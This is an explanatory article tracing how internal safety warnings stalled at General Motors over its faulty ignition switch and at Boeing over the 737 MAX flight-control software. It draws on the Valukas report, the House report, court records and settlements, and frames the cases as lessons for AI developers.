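# How safety warnings stalled in the GM ignition switch and Boeing 737 MAX cases, and what AI developers can learn from them

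## What went wrong at General Motors and Boeing, and what are the sources?

General Motors (GM) recalled cars with faulty ignition switches in 2014, and the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in 2019. In both cases, a dangerous product stayed in use although people inside the manufacturer had seen signs of the danger. GM had used a cheap switch that turned too easily, and Boeing's software could push an aircraft's nose down because of one bad sensor reading. Lawyers, prosecutors and congressional staff later examined both companies' internal records, so outsiders can trace individual warnings and see where they stopped. This makes the cases useful to other companies whose staff may notice a danger before their managers do, including developers of advanced AI.

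### The ignition switch

A car's ignition key turns a switch between positions. In "run" the engine and electrical systems are on, while in "accessory" the engine is off and only minor equipment has power. A small spring-loaded pin, the detent plunger, keeps the key where the driver left it. According to the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, GM had two plunger designs to choose from for its Saturn Ion in the autumn of 2001, a long one that held the key firmly and a short one that let it slip to "accessory" while the car was moving. GM went into production with the short one. McSwain Engineering found in *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014) that moving a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt switch out of "run" took 9.24 newton-centimetres of torque, or turning force, compared with 17.57 for the later replacement part.

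When the key slipped, the engine cut out and the steering and brakes lost power assistance. The front airbags could lose power too. GM told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that receives defect notices and oversees recalls, that the key was more likely to slip if the key ring was heavy, or if the car hit something or ran off the road. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM adds that whether the airbags worked could depend on when the key moved relative to when the crash sensors started working. The jolt of leaving the road could therefore disable the airbags just before a crash.

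GM's engineers knew about the stalls from the start of production. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the delay for GM, told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers did not regard stalling as a safety issue. He also testified that those who looked into the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

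The number of people the switch killed is uncertain. GM at first believed it was 13. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). The compensation fund that GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg accepted 124 of 473 death claims, according to its final report, reproduced by Autoblog (2015). The fund did no engineering tests of whether the switch had caused a particular death. It also ignored driver fault, although the files in 92 of the 124 cases held clear evidence of factors such as speeding, drinking or an unfastened seat belt. The rejected claims "couldn't support any connection to the ignition switch", the fund's deputy director, Camille Biros, said in the Los Angeles Times' *GM ignition switch fund pays out $594.5 million* (2015). The figure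 of 124 therefore counts deaths for which GM offered money under a lenient standard. It may include deaths that the switch did not cause, and it excludes deaths for which no family filed a claim.

### The flight control software

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous generation's and sit differently on the aircraft, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this on each side of the fuselage, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development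 & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that MCAS acted on only one of them. It therefore could not check a false reading against the other sensor. Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction, but most of them did not know that the system existed.

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave a false reading and the MCAS software pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding on the flight deck worked out the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer control. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew lacked the information that could have helped them most. On October 29, 2018, that crew struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations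 before Lion Air flight 610 hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. All 189 people on board died, and a diver later died while recovering bodies.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings after a normal takeoff. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX, and on March 13 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified it two years earlier, did the same.

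### The two timelines

| | GM ignition switch | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2002: one engineer approves a switch below GM's own torque specification | March 8, 2017: the FAA certifies the aircraft |
| Entry into use | 2003 model year (Saturn Ion), then 2005 (Chevrolet Cobalt) | May 2017: first passenger service, with Malindo Air |
| First internal knowledge | Before production: tests show low torque. 2004–05: reports of stalls. By 2011: staff suspect a link between the switch and airbag failures. Spring 2012: they have established it | By 2016: a Boeing employee doing certification work for the FAA raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation |
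| Deaths | 124 accepted by the compensation fund | 346 in two crashes |
| Recall or grounding | February 7, 2014: first recall, of 619,122 cars; by March 28 the total is 2,190,934 in the United States | March 13, 2019: the FAA grounds the aircraft |

The length of GM's delay depends on the starting point. It was about twelve years from the approval of the switch, and about nine or ten from the first reports of Cobalt stalls. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, counted roughly 20 months, starting in the spring of 2012, by which time GM staff had connected the switch to the airbags. Counting from the approval implies that GM knew of a danger then, when its engineers knew only that the part failed a specification. GM later admitted that during the 20-month period it knew of a safety defect and told neither the regulator nor the public.

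### Three ways for a warning to fail

Escalation means passing a safety concern to someone with the authority to stop, recall or change the product. Telling a colleague who lacks that authority is not escalation, even if the message is urgent.

A "stalled" warning may mean that nobody recognized the danger. According to Valukas, the Cobalt engineers didn't recognize it in 2004 and 2005. They knew of many engine stalls, but they considered them a nuisance and argued over whether a fix was worth its cost.

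In other cases, someone recognized the danger but did not pass it on, or not far enough. By the spring of 2012, some GM supervisors and company lawyers knew about the airbag problem, as did the engineers investigating it. But GM's board members never received internal reports on the switches, according to an anonymous Wall Street Journal source cited by Huddleston (2014) in Fortune.

Other concerns did reach people with authority, who did not act on them. In the clearest example in the House report, FAA specialists judged certain Boeing designs potentially unsafe, and FAA managers overruled them and sided with the company. The case of the Boeing employee who raised concerns in 2016 is harder to classify, because a single warning can fail in more than one way. His colleagues dismissed some of his points or did not look into them properly, and he did not take them to the FAA.

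The effect of legal threats depends on which failure occurred. If no employee has recognized the danger, a threat of punishment cannot make anyone report it, although it may make the company search harder for problems. Once an employee has recognized the danger, the threat can lead them to speak up for fear of the penalty for silence, or to stay quiet for fear of writing a memo that later turns up in court.

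### Four kinds of legal exposure

Legal exposure is the risk that a company or person will be sued, fined or prosecuted. These risks fall on different people and different acts trigger them, so it helps to consider them separately.

In civil claims, injured people and bereaved families ask a court for compensation. They may also ask for punitive damages, which are meant to punish reckless or malicious conduct. GM's fund offered to settle such claims out of court, and anyone who accepted gave up the right to sue. It offered a total of $594.5 million on 399 claims.

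A carmaker that has determined that a defect is safety-related has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it can be fined for a late notice even if nobody has crashed. In May 2014 GM admitted that it had missed the deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. The NHTSA order gives the rate as up to $7,000 per violation, with each vehicle counting separately, so 5,000 cars were enough to reach the maximum. GM recalled more than two million, so the size of the fine no longer depended on how many people were at risk.

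Federal prosecutors charged GM as a company in September 2015 with a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. They suspended the case under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge and later drop it if the company pays and meets set conditions. GM paid $900 million.

In a personal prosecution the defendant is an individual, and an employer cannot serve a prison sentence for an employee. JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reported that no individual employees were to face charges in the GM settlement. An engineer or lawyer at GM could thus work for a company heavily exposed to the other three kinds of risk while facing little of it personally.

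### The Valukas report

Most of what outsiders know about events inside GM comes from *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), usually called the Valukas report. In March 2014, GM hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, who had earlier investigated the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers. He delivered the report to the board on May 29. It is 325 pages long, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

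The choice of investigator drew criticism at once. *GM ignition-switch recall poses first big test for new CEO* (Klayman, Lienert and Brown, 2014), a Reuters article, reported that Jenner & Block had worked for GM since 2002 and had been its lead outside counsel when the company returned to the stock market in 2010. GM's own general counsel, Michael Millikin, was to lead the inquiry with Valukas, even though the conduct of GM's lawyers was part of what needed explaining. Monroe Freedman, a legal ethics scholar at Hofstra University, told Reuters that he saw a conflict of interest because the firm might want to stay on good terms with a client. Stephen Gillers of New York University thought that hiring firms that already knew GM made sense for efficiency. GM denied any conflict. Its board later hired another law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, for its own inquiry, according to a Detroit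 News report that Huddleston relayed.

Valukas answered the doubts in his testimony by describing his method. He said GM had given his team "unfettered access" to witnesses and documents and had asked for an unvarnished account. The team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, collected more than 41 million documents and examined copies of hard drives, including those of top executives. It checked what employees said against the documents and other witnesses' accounts. He said others would have to decide whether witnesses were credible, whether anyone was civilly or criminally liable, and which accidents the switch had caused.

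The report harshly criticized GM's engineers, lawyers and committees, and GM dismissed 15 employees. The report cleared Millikin and the chief executive, Mary Barra, and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), a notice from an association of former US attorneys. Millikin's clearance is the finding that most needs support from another source, because GM had named him joint leader of the inquiry.

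The Center for Auto Safety rejected the Valukas report's whole account. On the day of publication, its director, Clarence Ditlow, called the report an "elaborate whitewash" in the *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) and pointed out that nobody had asked who chose the short plunger in 2001. Twelve days later he wrote to Valukas that the report constructed "what amounts to a corporate defense against criminal charges". His letter (Center for Auto Safety, 2014) focuses on two main omissions. First, carmakers must regularly send NHTSA summaries of death and injury claims, and Valukas had set aside as routine the 2,039 that GM filed on the recalled models. Second, the report described some of GM's dealings with NHTSA over stalling in two other models but left out the safety recall that a senior GM committee approved for them in May 2004. A federal court had told GM in 1976 that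 a car that stops running on the road is a safety hazard.

The 2004 recall weakens Valukas's account. It took place in the same year that Cobalt engineers were classifying stalls as a non-safety matter, and it makes it hard to believe that GM as a company had never understood the danger. It does not show that the Cobalt engineers knew of the decision to recall. The report's omissions also don't prove Ditlow's further claim that its purpose was to prevent prosecution. The 2,039 reports are claims of death or injury on the recalled models, not a count of switch failures. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, raised a different objection. It said that in-house lawyers do not personally review every document in every case, and that junior lawyers tend to stay within the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain of a problem.

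The criminal case provides a partial check on the Valukas report. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York praised GM's internal investigation as "swift and robust" and used the facts it produced, which supports the report's reliability as a record of events. The prosecutors went further than Valukas on concealment. They found that GM staff had taken active steps to keep the airbag inquiry "offline", outside the regular recall process, and GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. The Valukas report is therefore more reliable on who received which document and when than on anyone's motives.

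### The House report

The main source on Boeing is a report that Democratic staff of the House transportation committee wrote after an 18-month investigation, when Democrats held the majority. The report has no commercial tie to Boeing, but it comes from one political party. The staff held five hearings and about two dozen official interviews, and used some 600,000 pages of documents from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Whistleblowers also contacted them directly.

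Republicans on the committee did not endorse the report. Their senior member, Sam Graves of Missouri, said the inquiry "began by concluding that our system was broken and worked backwards from there", according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. He and Garret Graves of Louisiana added that the report contained nothing new and that other inquiries had not called for wholesale reform of certification, according to BloombergQuint's *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max*. In these statements, the two men objected to the verdict on the FAA's system but did not dispute the authenticity of the Boeing emails and test records that show where warnings stopped. Boeing (2020) said it had cooperated fully and adopted many recommendations from the reviews, and a company spokesman spoke of "mistakes we have made". Within weeks the committee took up a bill that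 addressed the report's recommendations, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) presented it as bipartisan.

A plainer weakness of the House investigation is that it interviewed fewer people. Valukas's team questioned roughly ten times as many people as the House staff did, and the House staff had to cover a regulator as well as a manufacturer. They did interview Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, two of the most senior managers of the 737 MAX program. For many others at Boeing, readers have to infer what they understood at the time from what they wrote.

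## Why did GM's engineers and committees fail to act on the switch?

GM's recall procedure allowed for a quick decision. The company described the procedure in a statement of facts that it admitted when it settled the criminal case, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Engineers in a group called Product Investigations looked into a suspected safety problem and presented it at a weekly meeting. If the three people responsible at that meeting, one of them a lawyer, thought it might be a safety defect, they sent it to a review committee for a preliminary decision. Three vice presidents, who made up the Executive Field Action Decision Committee, then made the final decision on a recall, typically within about a week of the review committee's meeting.

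A warning about the switch therefore had to reach those three vice presidents. According to the Valukas report, they first considered the switch on December 17, 2013, almost twelve years after a GM engineer approved the part.

### A part below specification

GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the key from "run" to "accessory". Ray DeGiorgio, the switch's design release engineer, was responsible for getting it into production. Delphi, the supplier, tested early versions in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly scored them "Not OK". In February 2002 a Delphi engineer reported torque as low as 9.5 newton-centimetres, more than a third below the minimum, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. The engineer also warned that a fix could crack parts inside the switch, wear out the plunger mechanism early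 and interfere with the electrical functions.

According to Fortune (2014), DeGiorgio could either do nothing or change the switch and delay production. He told Delphi to "maintain present course" and wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". The part had needed repeated repairs since March 2001, and he was reportedly more concerned with starting problems than with a key that turned too easily. In March 2002 he recommended the same switch for the Cobalt.

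Valukas's team found nobody at GM other than DeGiorgio who knew before 2013 that the switch had failed its specification, according to NBC News' *GM Report*. He should at least have told his managers and the engineers who were about to put the part into a second car. Delphi knew about the test results, but its contact at GM was DeGiorgio.

More than one engineer knew about the problem before production. GM admitted in the statement of facts that "certain GM engineers" knew by then that the key could slip out of "run". A GM report on the Ion from July 2001 had also noted the switch's "low detent plunger force". This is compatible with Valukas's account of a secret kept by one man if the other engineers knew that the key turned easily but not that the torque was below a written limit. In that case, GM had evidence of the weakness on file before it sold any of the cars. Later investigators lacked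 the comparison with the specification, which would have shown them that the part failed GM's own standard.

### How a stall became a matter of convenience

Complaints started almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. GM employees driving early Ions and Cobalts also reported stalls, and some traced them to the key. The engineers who handled these reports filed the problem under "customer convenience" (Valukas report, quoted in Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*). They reasoned that a driver could still get the car to the side of the road without power steering. Valukas summarized their view of the stalls as "annoying but not particularly problematic" (quoted in MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014).

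The engineers did not know that a slipped key also disabled the airbags, so they considered only the stall. They imagined a car coasting to the kerb, and the risk seemed modest.

This mistake about a technical fact changed what the committees discussed. GM had to recall cars with a known safety defect whatever the repair cost, but it could weigh the cost of fixing a convenience problem against the benefit and decide to do nothing. Valukas told the Senate subcommittee that the engineers focused on cost because they didn't recognize that they were dealing with a safety defect.

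That explanation holds for the airbags but is less convincing for the stall itself. In 2004 and 2005, the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager thought the switch was a potential safety problem because a driver could suddenly lose power steering and power brakes. He reached this view without considering the airbags. He wanted a remedy regardless of cost, but his colleagues overruled him. The Center for Auto Safety noted that stalling had been the subject of more than 300 safety recalls, so his view was not unusual in the industry. The engineers underrated the danger partly because they did not know how the switch affected the airbags, but they also judged that losing power steering and power brakes on the road was not dangerous in itself.

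### The committees of 2004 and 2005

GM opened six engineering inquiries into the switch over five years, starting in November 2004. All six concerned changes to new cars on the production line. None was a recall review, so the engineers were not considering what to do about cars that customers already owned.

Proposals went to two committees, CPIT and VAPIR (Vehicle and Process Integration Review). GM had put engineers from many of the car's systems on VAPIR so that they would notice when a fault in one system affected another. It was the obvious place to ask what happened to the airbags when the key was in the "accessory" position. A presentation to VAPIR on March 1, 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch.

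The engineers closed the inquiry that month without action. They had considered a stronger switch and a different key, and concluded that neither represented "an acceptable business case". They thought that each change would take too long and cost too much, and that neither would completely prevent the key from turning while the car was moving. The last objection makes sense if the problem is only a nuisance, since a partial fix may not be worth the money, but it would be a poor reason to leave a safety defect alone when a partial fix could still prevent deaths.

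The possible fixes were cheap. *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that GM's engineering files put a redesigned switch at 90 cents a part plus about $400,000 for tooling. Changing the head of the key would have cost less than a dollar a car. The key's slot let the key ring hang off-centre, which gave its weight more leverage on the key. A round hole would have reduced that leverage.

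DeGiorgio's silence may have led GM to mishandle another report. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a set of slides prepared for the recall decision, lists an October 2004 report that the key took little effort to turn and might turn while driving. GM closed that report with a code meaning "part met requirements". The part did not meet them, but an engineer who trusted the 2002 approval would have had no reason to doubt that it did.

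In February 2005, while the first inquiry was still open, GM notified its dealers that low torque could lead to stalls and loss of electrical systems. GM asked them to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. It did not send the notice to owners, and the notice did not cover the Ion.

In May 2005 a brand quality manager opened a second inquiry after another customer complaint, noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts because of the fault. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key with a hole on 2007 Cobalts. They later dropped the plan, and GM did not make the change until August 2009.

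The warning came closest to the recall process in June 2005. After journalists test-driving the Cobalt experienced the stalls, two GM safety executives drove one themselves and found that a driver's knee could easily knock the key out of "run". One of them was the senior manager of Product Investigations, the group that was supposed to start recall reviews. Insurance Journal reported that the product safety team tried to reproduce the complaints in a company parking lot, where a sudden stall does not feel dangerous. According to GM's history of the problem, an investigation opened on June 23 and closed on June 28 with a plan to send dealers a service bulletin. The company then told a newspaper that it did not consider the stalls a safety issue. A writer at the Cleveland Plain Dealer found it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend they weren't.

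By that summer, people whose job was to begin the recall process had seen the fault themselves, yet they gave it the same label as the engineers had. In the bulletin, issued late in 2005, GM told dealers to add a plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. Drivers who never complained to a dealer kept the original key.

According to NAFUSA, Valukas wrote that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not establish who had made the decisions. Each committee could reject the proposal in front of it, but no one was responsible for making sure that one succeeded.

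### A new switch with the old part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a different switch, with a longer plunger and a spring with more coils, which made the key harder to knock out of "run". He did not give it a new part number, although manufacturers use part numbers to tell versions of a component apart. As a result, anyone who looked up the part saw the same switch listed for every model year.

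Because the new switch kept the old part number, GM's investigators years later could not tell from the records when it had gone into production, or which cars had received it as a replacement from dealers' mixed stocks. The change to the switch also did not fix cars already on the road.

The redesigned switch was a modest improvement. Delphi told congressional investigators that most of the redesigned switches it tested measured 15 newton-centimetres or less, compared with below 10 for most of the originals, according to GardnerWeb's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*. The specification required at least 15, so many of the new switches probably failed it too.

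DeGiorgio and Delphi knew about the change, but Product Investigations needed to know too, because strengthening a part for new cars is a reason to re-examine the old ones. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) reported that DeGiorgio authorized the change secretly and later misled colleagues who were looking into complaints. Valukas called the unchanged part number a concealment, though his report establishes what DeGiorgio did more firmly than why. At a June 2014 House hearing, Representative Diana DeGette complained that the report did not fully explain either the original approval or the redesign, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016).

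### What outsiders had worked out by 2007

In 2006 a Cobalt crashed in St. Croix County, Wisconsin, and state trooper Keith Young investigated. The car's crash recorder showed that the ignition had been in "accessory" at impact. Young told NBC News (*"On Deaf Ears"*) that he had explained his early findings to an NHTSA representative that November. He had also given the recorder data to a contract investigator. Indiana University investigators examined the crash too, and in 2007 both they and Young linked the key's position to the airbags' failure to deploy.

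GM had Young's report in its files from 2007 but learned this only in 2014, when Valukas's team went through the records. GM had also reported the crash to NHTSA as a claim, but according to the Center for Auto Safety it listed the component involved as "Unknown". The reporting system had no code for an ignition switch, so a clerk could fill in the form honestly without drawing attention to the switch.

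In 2007, GM staff began to notice that Cobalt airbags were failing to deploy in crashes. The company assigned an engineer to follow these cases but didn't ask him for a specific result or set a deadline, according to Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*. Valukas found that GM staff did not make full use of the company's own databases. The trooper had investigated why the airbags in one wrecked car didn't deploy. GM had the same evidence and more, but it was spread across departments, and no one had the job of putting it together.

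NHTSA also missed the chance. When Young saw news of the recall in 2014, he immediately thought of the St. Croix County crash, which he had assumed somebody had dealt with.

### The investigation that began in 2011

In August 2011, when staff already suspected the switch, GM assigned an investigator to the airbag failures. In May 2012, investigators used a torque tool at a salvage yard to measure how easily the key turned in 44 cars. That July, they searched GM's records for stalls that left no fault code. The slides list these stall reports alongside the airbag failures for each model year of the Cobalt and its sister model, the Pontiac G5.

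| Model year | Stall reports per 100,000 cars a year | Airbag failures counted by October 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.3 | 11 |
| 2006 | 2.9 | 7 |
| 2007 | 0.7 | 5 |
| 2008 | about 0 | 0 |
| 2009 | 0 | 0 |

Stalls and airbag failures faded out over the same model years, as one would expect if a better switch had arrived partway through the 2007 models. (GM excluded one failure in a 2008 car because a sensor fault had disabled the system before the crash.) But stall reports had already fallen by almost half between the 2005 and 2006 models, before the switch changed. And of the 23 cars whose airbags had failed, 13 had the key in "accessory" and one had it in "off", but the recorders in eight showed "run". An engineer in 2012 could reasonably have thought that the switch did not explain everything.

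The false part number made this worse. When the investigators asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, he said it had not. They believed him, and according to Jalopnik they never compared an old switch with a new one. Taking apart two switches would have cost far less than the statistical studies and consultants GM used between 2011 and 2013.

Confusion about the model years explains only part of the delay. Some staff had connected the switch to the airbags by the spring of 2012, and GM did not need a complete explanation to know that it had a safety defect. GM admitted that the people responsible for taking defects through the recall process delayed this one until they could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" it. Prosecutors alleged in the criminal charge that they delayed because GM engineers and executives feared harm to the business and wanted answers ready for any question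 from NHTSA, journalists or customers.

The three vice presidents could vote only on cases that came to them through the formal steps, and GM staff kept this one out of those steps by working "offline." Meanwhile, GM employees gave NHTSA presentations in October 2012 and November 2013 about how reliably the company's recall process worked.

Mary Barra, who became chief executive in 2014, had been executive vice president for global product development since 2011. DeGette pointed out that the staff responsible for vehicle safety reported to Barra directly or through others, and that at least one executive working on the switch reported to her directly. Valukas found that Barra had not known about the defect. If he was right, the information reached someone who reported directly to her but was not passed on to her.

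### Ten more months

In the spring of 2013, an expert for a family suing GM took apart an old switch and a newer one and showed that they were different, which resolved the main puzzle about the model years. GM announced the first recall ten months later, in February 2014.

About six of those months passed before GM got Delphi's confirmation of the 2006 change, on October 29, 2013. Delphi made the part, so it could presumably have supplied the details much earlier if anyone had pressed for them. The case reached the vice presidents seven weeks later, on December 17, but they did not order a recall until January 31, 2014.

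According to the Valukas report, nobody told the vice presidents at the December meeting that people had died. The surviving slides show how this could happen. The first page describes the fault and cites "23 allegations of front airbag nondeployment", but doesn't mention deaths. Those appear much later, in the backup pages, where GM classed five of the 23 crashes as fatal. One of the five killed both the driver and the front passenger, bringing the deaths in the slides to six. Two more people had survived with severe injuries, one of them quadriplegic.

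The omission mattered because the slides compared the Cobalt with a 2002 case in which GM had recalled large trucks over a different airbag fault. When GM decided on that recall, the trucks had 0.77 incidents per 100,000 vehicles a year. The 2005 Cobalt had a higher rate, 0.89, but the later models had lower ones, and the rate for the three model years combined was 0.47. The slides also showed that reports were becoming less frequent, with only two in the previous 34 months. Given these figures, a vice president could reasonably have asked for more analysis. The backup pages compared injuries in the two cases and listed one fatal incident for the trucks and five for the Cobalt.

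On the first page, GM also estimated that it would cost $14.2 million to put inserts in the keys of 709,741 cars, or $37.7 million to replace the switches. Replacing the switches works out at about $53 a car, while improving the part at the outset would have added 90 cents to its cost. Another version, General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), covers 778,563 cars at $41.3 million. It no longer lists the driver's knee or heavy keys as causes, only the switch's torque.

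Some GM employees were already preparing for a recall while the vice presidents were undecided. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that emails from mid-December showed the company working with its supplier to get a better switch into production. GM did not tell NHTSA about this at the time, and the Valukas report does not mention it. The emails make it harder to believe that the remaining questions were about whether the switch needed replacing. They do not prove that GM had decided on a recall, because a manufacturer may sensibly line up parts before deciding to use them.

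### The nod, the salute and the messages about cost

Two phrases from the Valukas report (quoted in GM Authority, 2014) became shorthand for the affair. Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting nods in agreement to a plan but leaves with no intention of carrying it out. An unnamed witness described the "GM salute", which meant crossing one's arms and pointing outward at others to show that the responsibility was theirs. Valukas included both in his discussion of GM's culture, not as descriptions of any particular meeting about the switch.

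This evidence is thin because each image comes from a single witness, and the passage includes no count of how many others recognized it. Barra had spent decades at GM and was in a good position to know its habits, and the nod evidently had a name before she mentioned it. But a chief executive also stands to gain from an account that blames a general habit rather than particular leaders.

The committee history fits the salute better than the nod. Engineers agreed in 2005 to change the Cobalt's key, but they then formally rejected the plan instead of quietly forgetting it. The lack of anyone responsible for the decision is well documented, and Valukas's description of the committees would support that conclusion even without the witness's gesture.

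Valukas's interviewees also reported hearing both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue and that cost was everything. He found no evidence that any employee had made an explicit trade-off between safety and cost over the switch. But DeGiorgio did weigh torque against the production schedule in 2002, and engineers rejected repairs in 2005 partly because of their price. Neither decision counted as a trade-off against safety, because the people making it had not classified the problem as a safety issue. GM's engineers could follow both messages because that classification determined which one applied. The Cobalt's performance manager, who thought the stalls were dangerous, wanted them fixed whatever the cost.

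## What did GM's lawyers know, and why did the general counsel not hear of it?

The company's lawyers began to see crashes and claims involving the switch in early 2006, when GM's engineers still regarded stalls as a nuisance. From 2010, outside counsel warned GM's lawyers that a jury might punish the company. But Michael Millikin, the general counsel, did not learn of the Cobalt lawsuits until January 2014, according to a summary of the Valukas report by the World Socialist Web Site (2014), a partisan outlet.

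### How GM settled injury claims

GM had one group of lawyers for safety issues and another for product liability cases, which are claims for injuries caused by defective products. Both groups had members on the committees that decided whether to settle, according to an ACC Docket article by a lawyer named Slavitt, who took his facts from the Valukas report. Engineers and claims administrators supported the committees. The safety lawyers could therefore see the claims, and the lawyers who valued the claims could consult engineers.

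The committees' main job was to estimate what each claim was worth and what a settlement would cost. Some of the lawyers believed they should also look for trends that pointed to a safety problem. Others did not, and they could do the job well, as they saw it, by evaluating each claim separately. Slavitt noted that the Valukas report cites no formal policy on whether the lawyers should look for trends.

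Lawyers below Millikin had the authority to approve large payments. The World Socialist Web Site reported that they agreed to a $5 million settlement for a single victim, and that he still did not know about the lawsuits. With that authority, they could have settled five similar crashes for $4 million each, $20 million in all, without asking him.

Delegating settlement approval by dollar amount helps a company control its spending, but it is a poor way to find dangerous products, because the size of a settlement depends on much besides the defect. When GM's outside lawyers valued a claim, they considered whether a jury would sympathize with the victim, who the family's lawyer was and what the state's law allowed. A string of similar crashes is usually more alarming than one expensive crash, but under this rule the general counsel could hear of only the expensive one.

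### The warnings from outside counsel

In the three best-documented cases, GM's outside lawyers at the firm King & Spalding sent its in-house lawyers an evaluation of each crash. Each evaluation gave the engineers' findings, the likely result of a trial and a recommendation. Jesse Furman (2015), the federal judge handling the lawsuits over the switch, summarized these evaluations in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* after the people suing GM asked him for access to more of King & Spalding's files.

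King & Spalding sent GM its evaluation of Hasaya Chansuthus's crash on November 2, 2010. Her 2006 Cobalt had been in a frontal collision, and the front airbags had not deployed. GM's engineers had found evidence of a sensing "anomaly". They suspected that the ignition switch could "bounce", so that the computer controlling the car's electrical functions would register the power as off while the car was still running, but they had not been able to reproduce the effect. The firm advised GM to settle, partly because of the anomaly. It thought there was enough evidence of a potential defect under Tennessee law to make punitive damages a real possibility at trial.

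More than three years before the recall, GM's lawyers had read that the ignition switch might be disabling the airbags, although the bounce theory did not include the weak spring and plunger that let the key turn.

On July 26, 2011, the firm evaluated Bridgette Sullivan's crash in a 2007 Cobalt, another frontal collision in which the airbags failed. It gave three possible technical explanations, including the same anomaly, which it still attributed to a bounce on a rough road. Since nobody could rule this out and a jury might award a large sum, the firm again advised GM to settle. Shareholders who later sued GM's directors alleged that this evaluation also warned of punitive damages, according to the Delaware ruling on their suit, *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015).

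GM settled with both claimants confidentially before either case went to court. It is less clear what else the in-house lawyers did with the warnings. GM assigned its airbag investigator within weeks of the Sullivan evaluation, so the claims may have helped start the engineers' inquiry. Neither evaluation reached the board. GM eventually identified 22 crashes, including the two behind these claims, that occurred between July 2005 and September 2012 and involved the "accessory" position and airbags that did not open.

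### The Melton case

Brooke Melton died in a side-impact crash in Georgia in 2010. Her 2005 Cobalt appeared to have lost power with its ignition in "accessory". Because of the side impact, the front airbags were not at issue, so her family's lawsuit concerned the stall itself, a danger GM's engineers had thought drivers could manage.

In its first evaluation of the case, on February 24, 2012, King & Spalding listed the bounce anomaly as one of three possible causes of the loss of power. The firm again considered settlement the most attractive option. But this time the family had already sued, and the case went on for another year and a half.

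During that time the family asked GM for documents about crashes or complaints connected with its December 2005 service bulletin about the key. On January 17, 2013, GM handed over engineering files but said it had found no incidents with an identified connection to the bulletin, and no documents about lawsuits or other claims over deaths or injuries from the alleged defect. By then GM had received King & Spalding's evaluations of the Chansuthus and Sullivan crashes.

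The family asked the Georgia court to order a fuller answer. At a hearing on February 7, King & Spalding said GM's responses matched its electronic searches, and the court told GM to provide "more definitive and specific" information. GM then produced thousands more pages, including documents that identified the Chansuthus and Sullivan crashes.

An email from December 2012 suggests how GM's lawyers had been deciding what was relevant. Harold Franklin of King & Spalding told Ronald Porter, an in-house lawyer at GM, that he was comfortable leaving the airbag investigation out of the response to the Melton family's request if it was "separate and distinct". This was an arguable reading of the request, since nobody claimed that Melton's front airbags should have opened. But the lawyers repeated the engineers' mistake by treating the stalls and the airbag failures as separate subjects.

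On April 29, 2013, the family's lawyers questioned DeGiorgio, the switch's engineer, under oath. GM's lawyers learned there that later Cobalts had a different switch, and privately called this a "bombshell". The family's investigator had discovered the difference by taking two switches apart.

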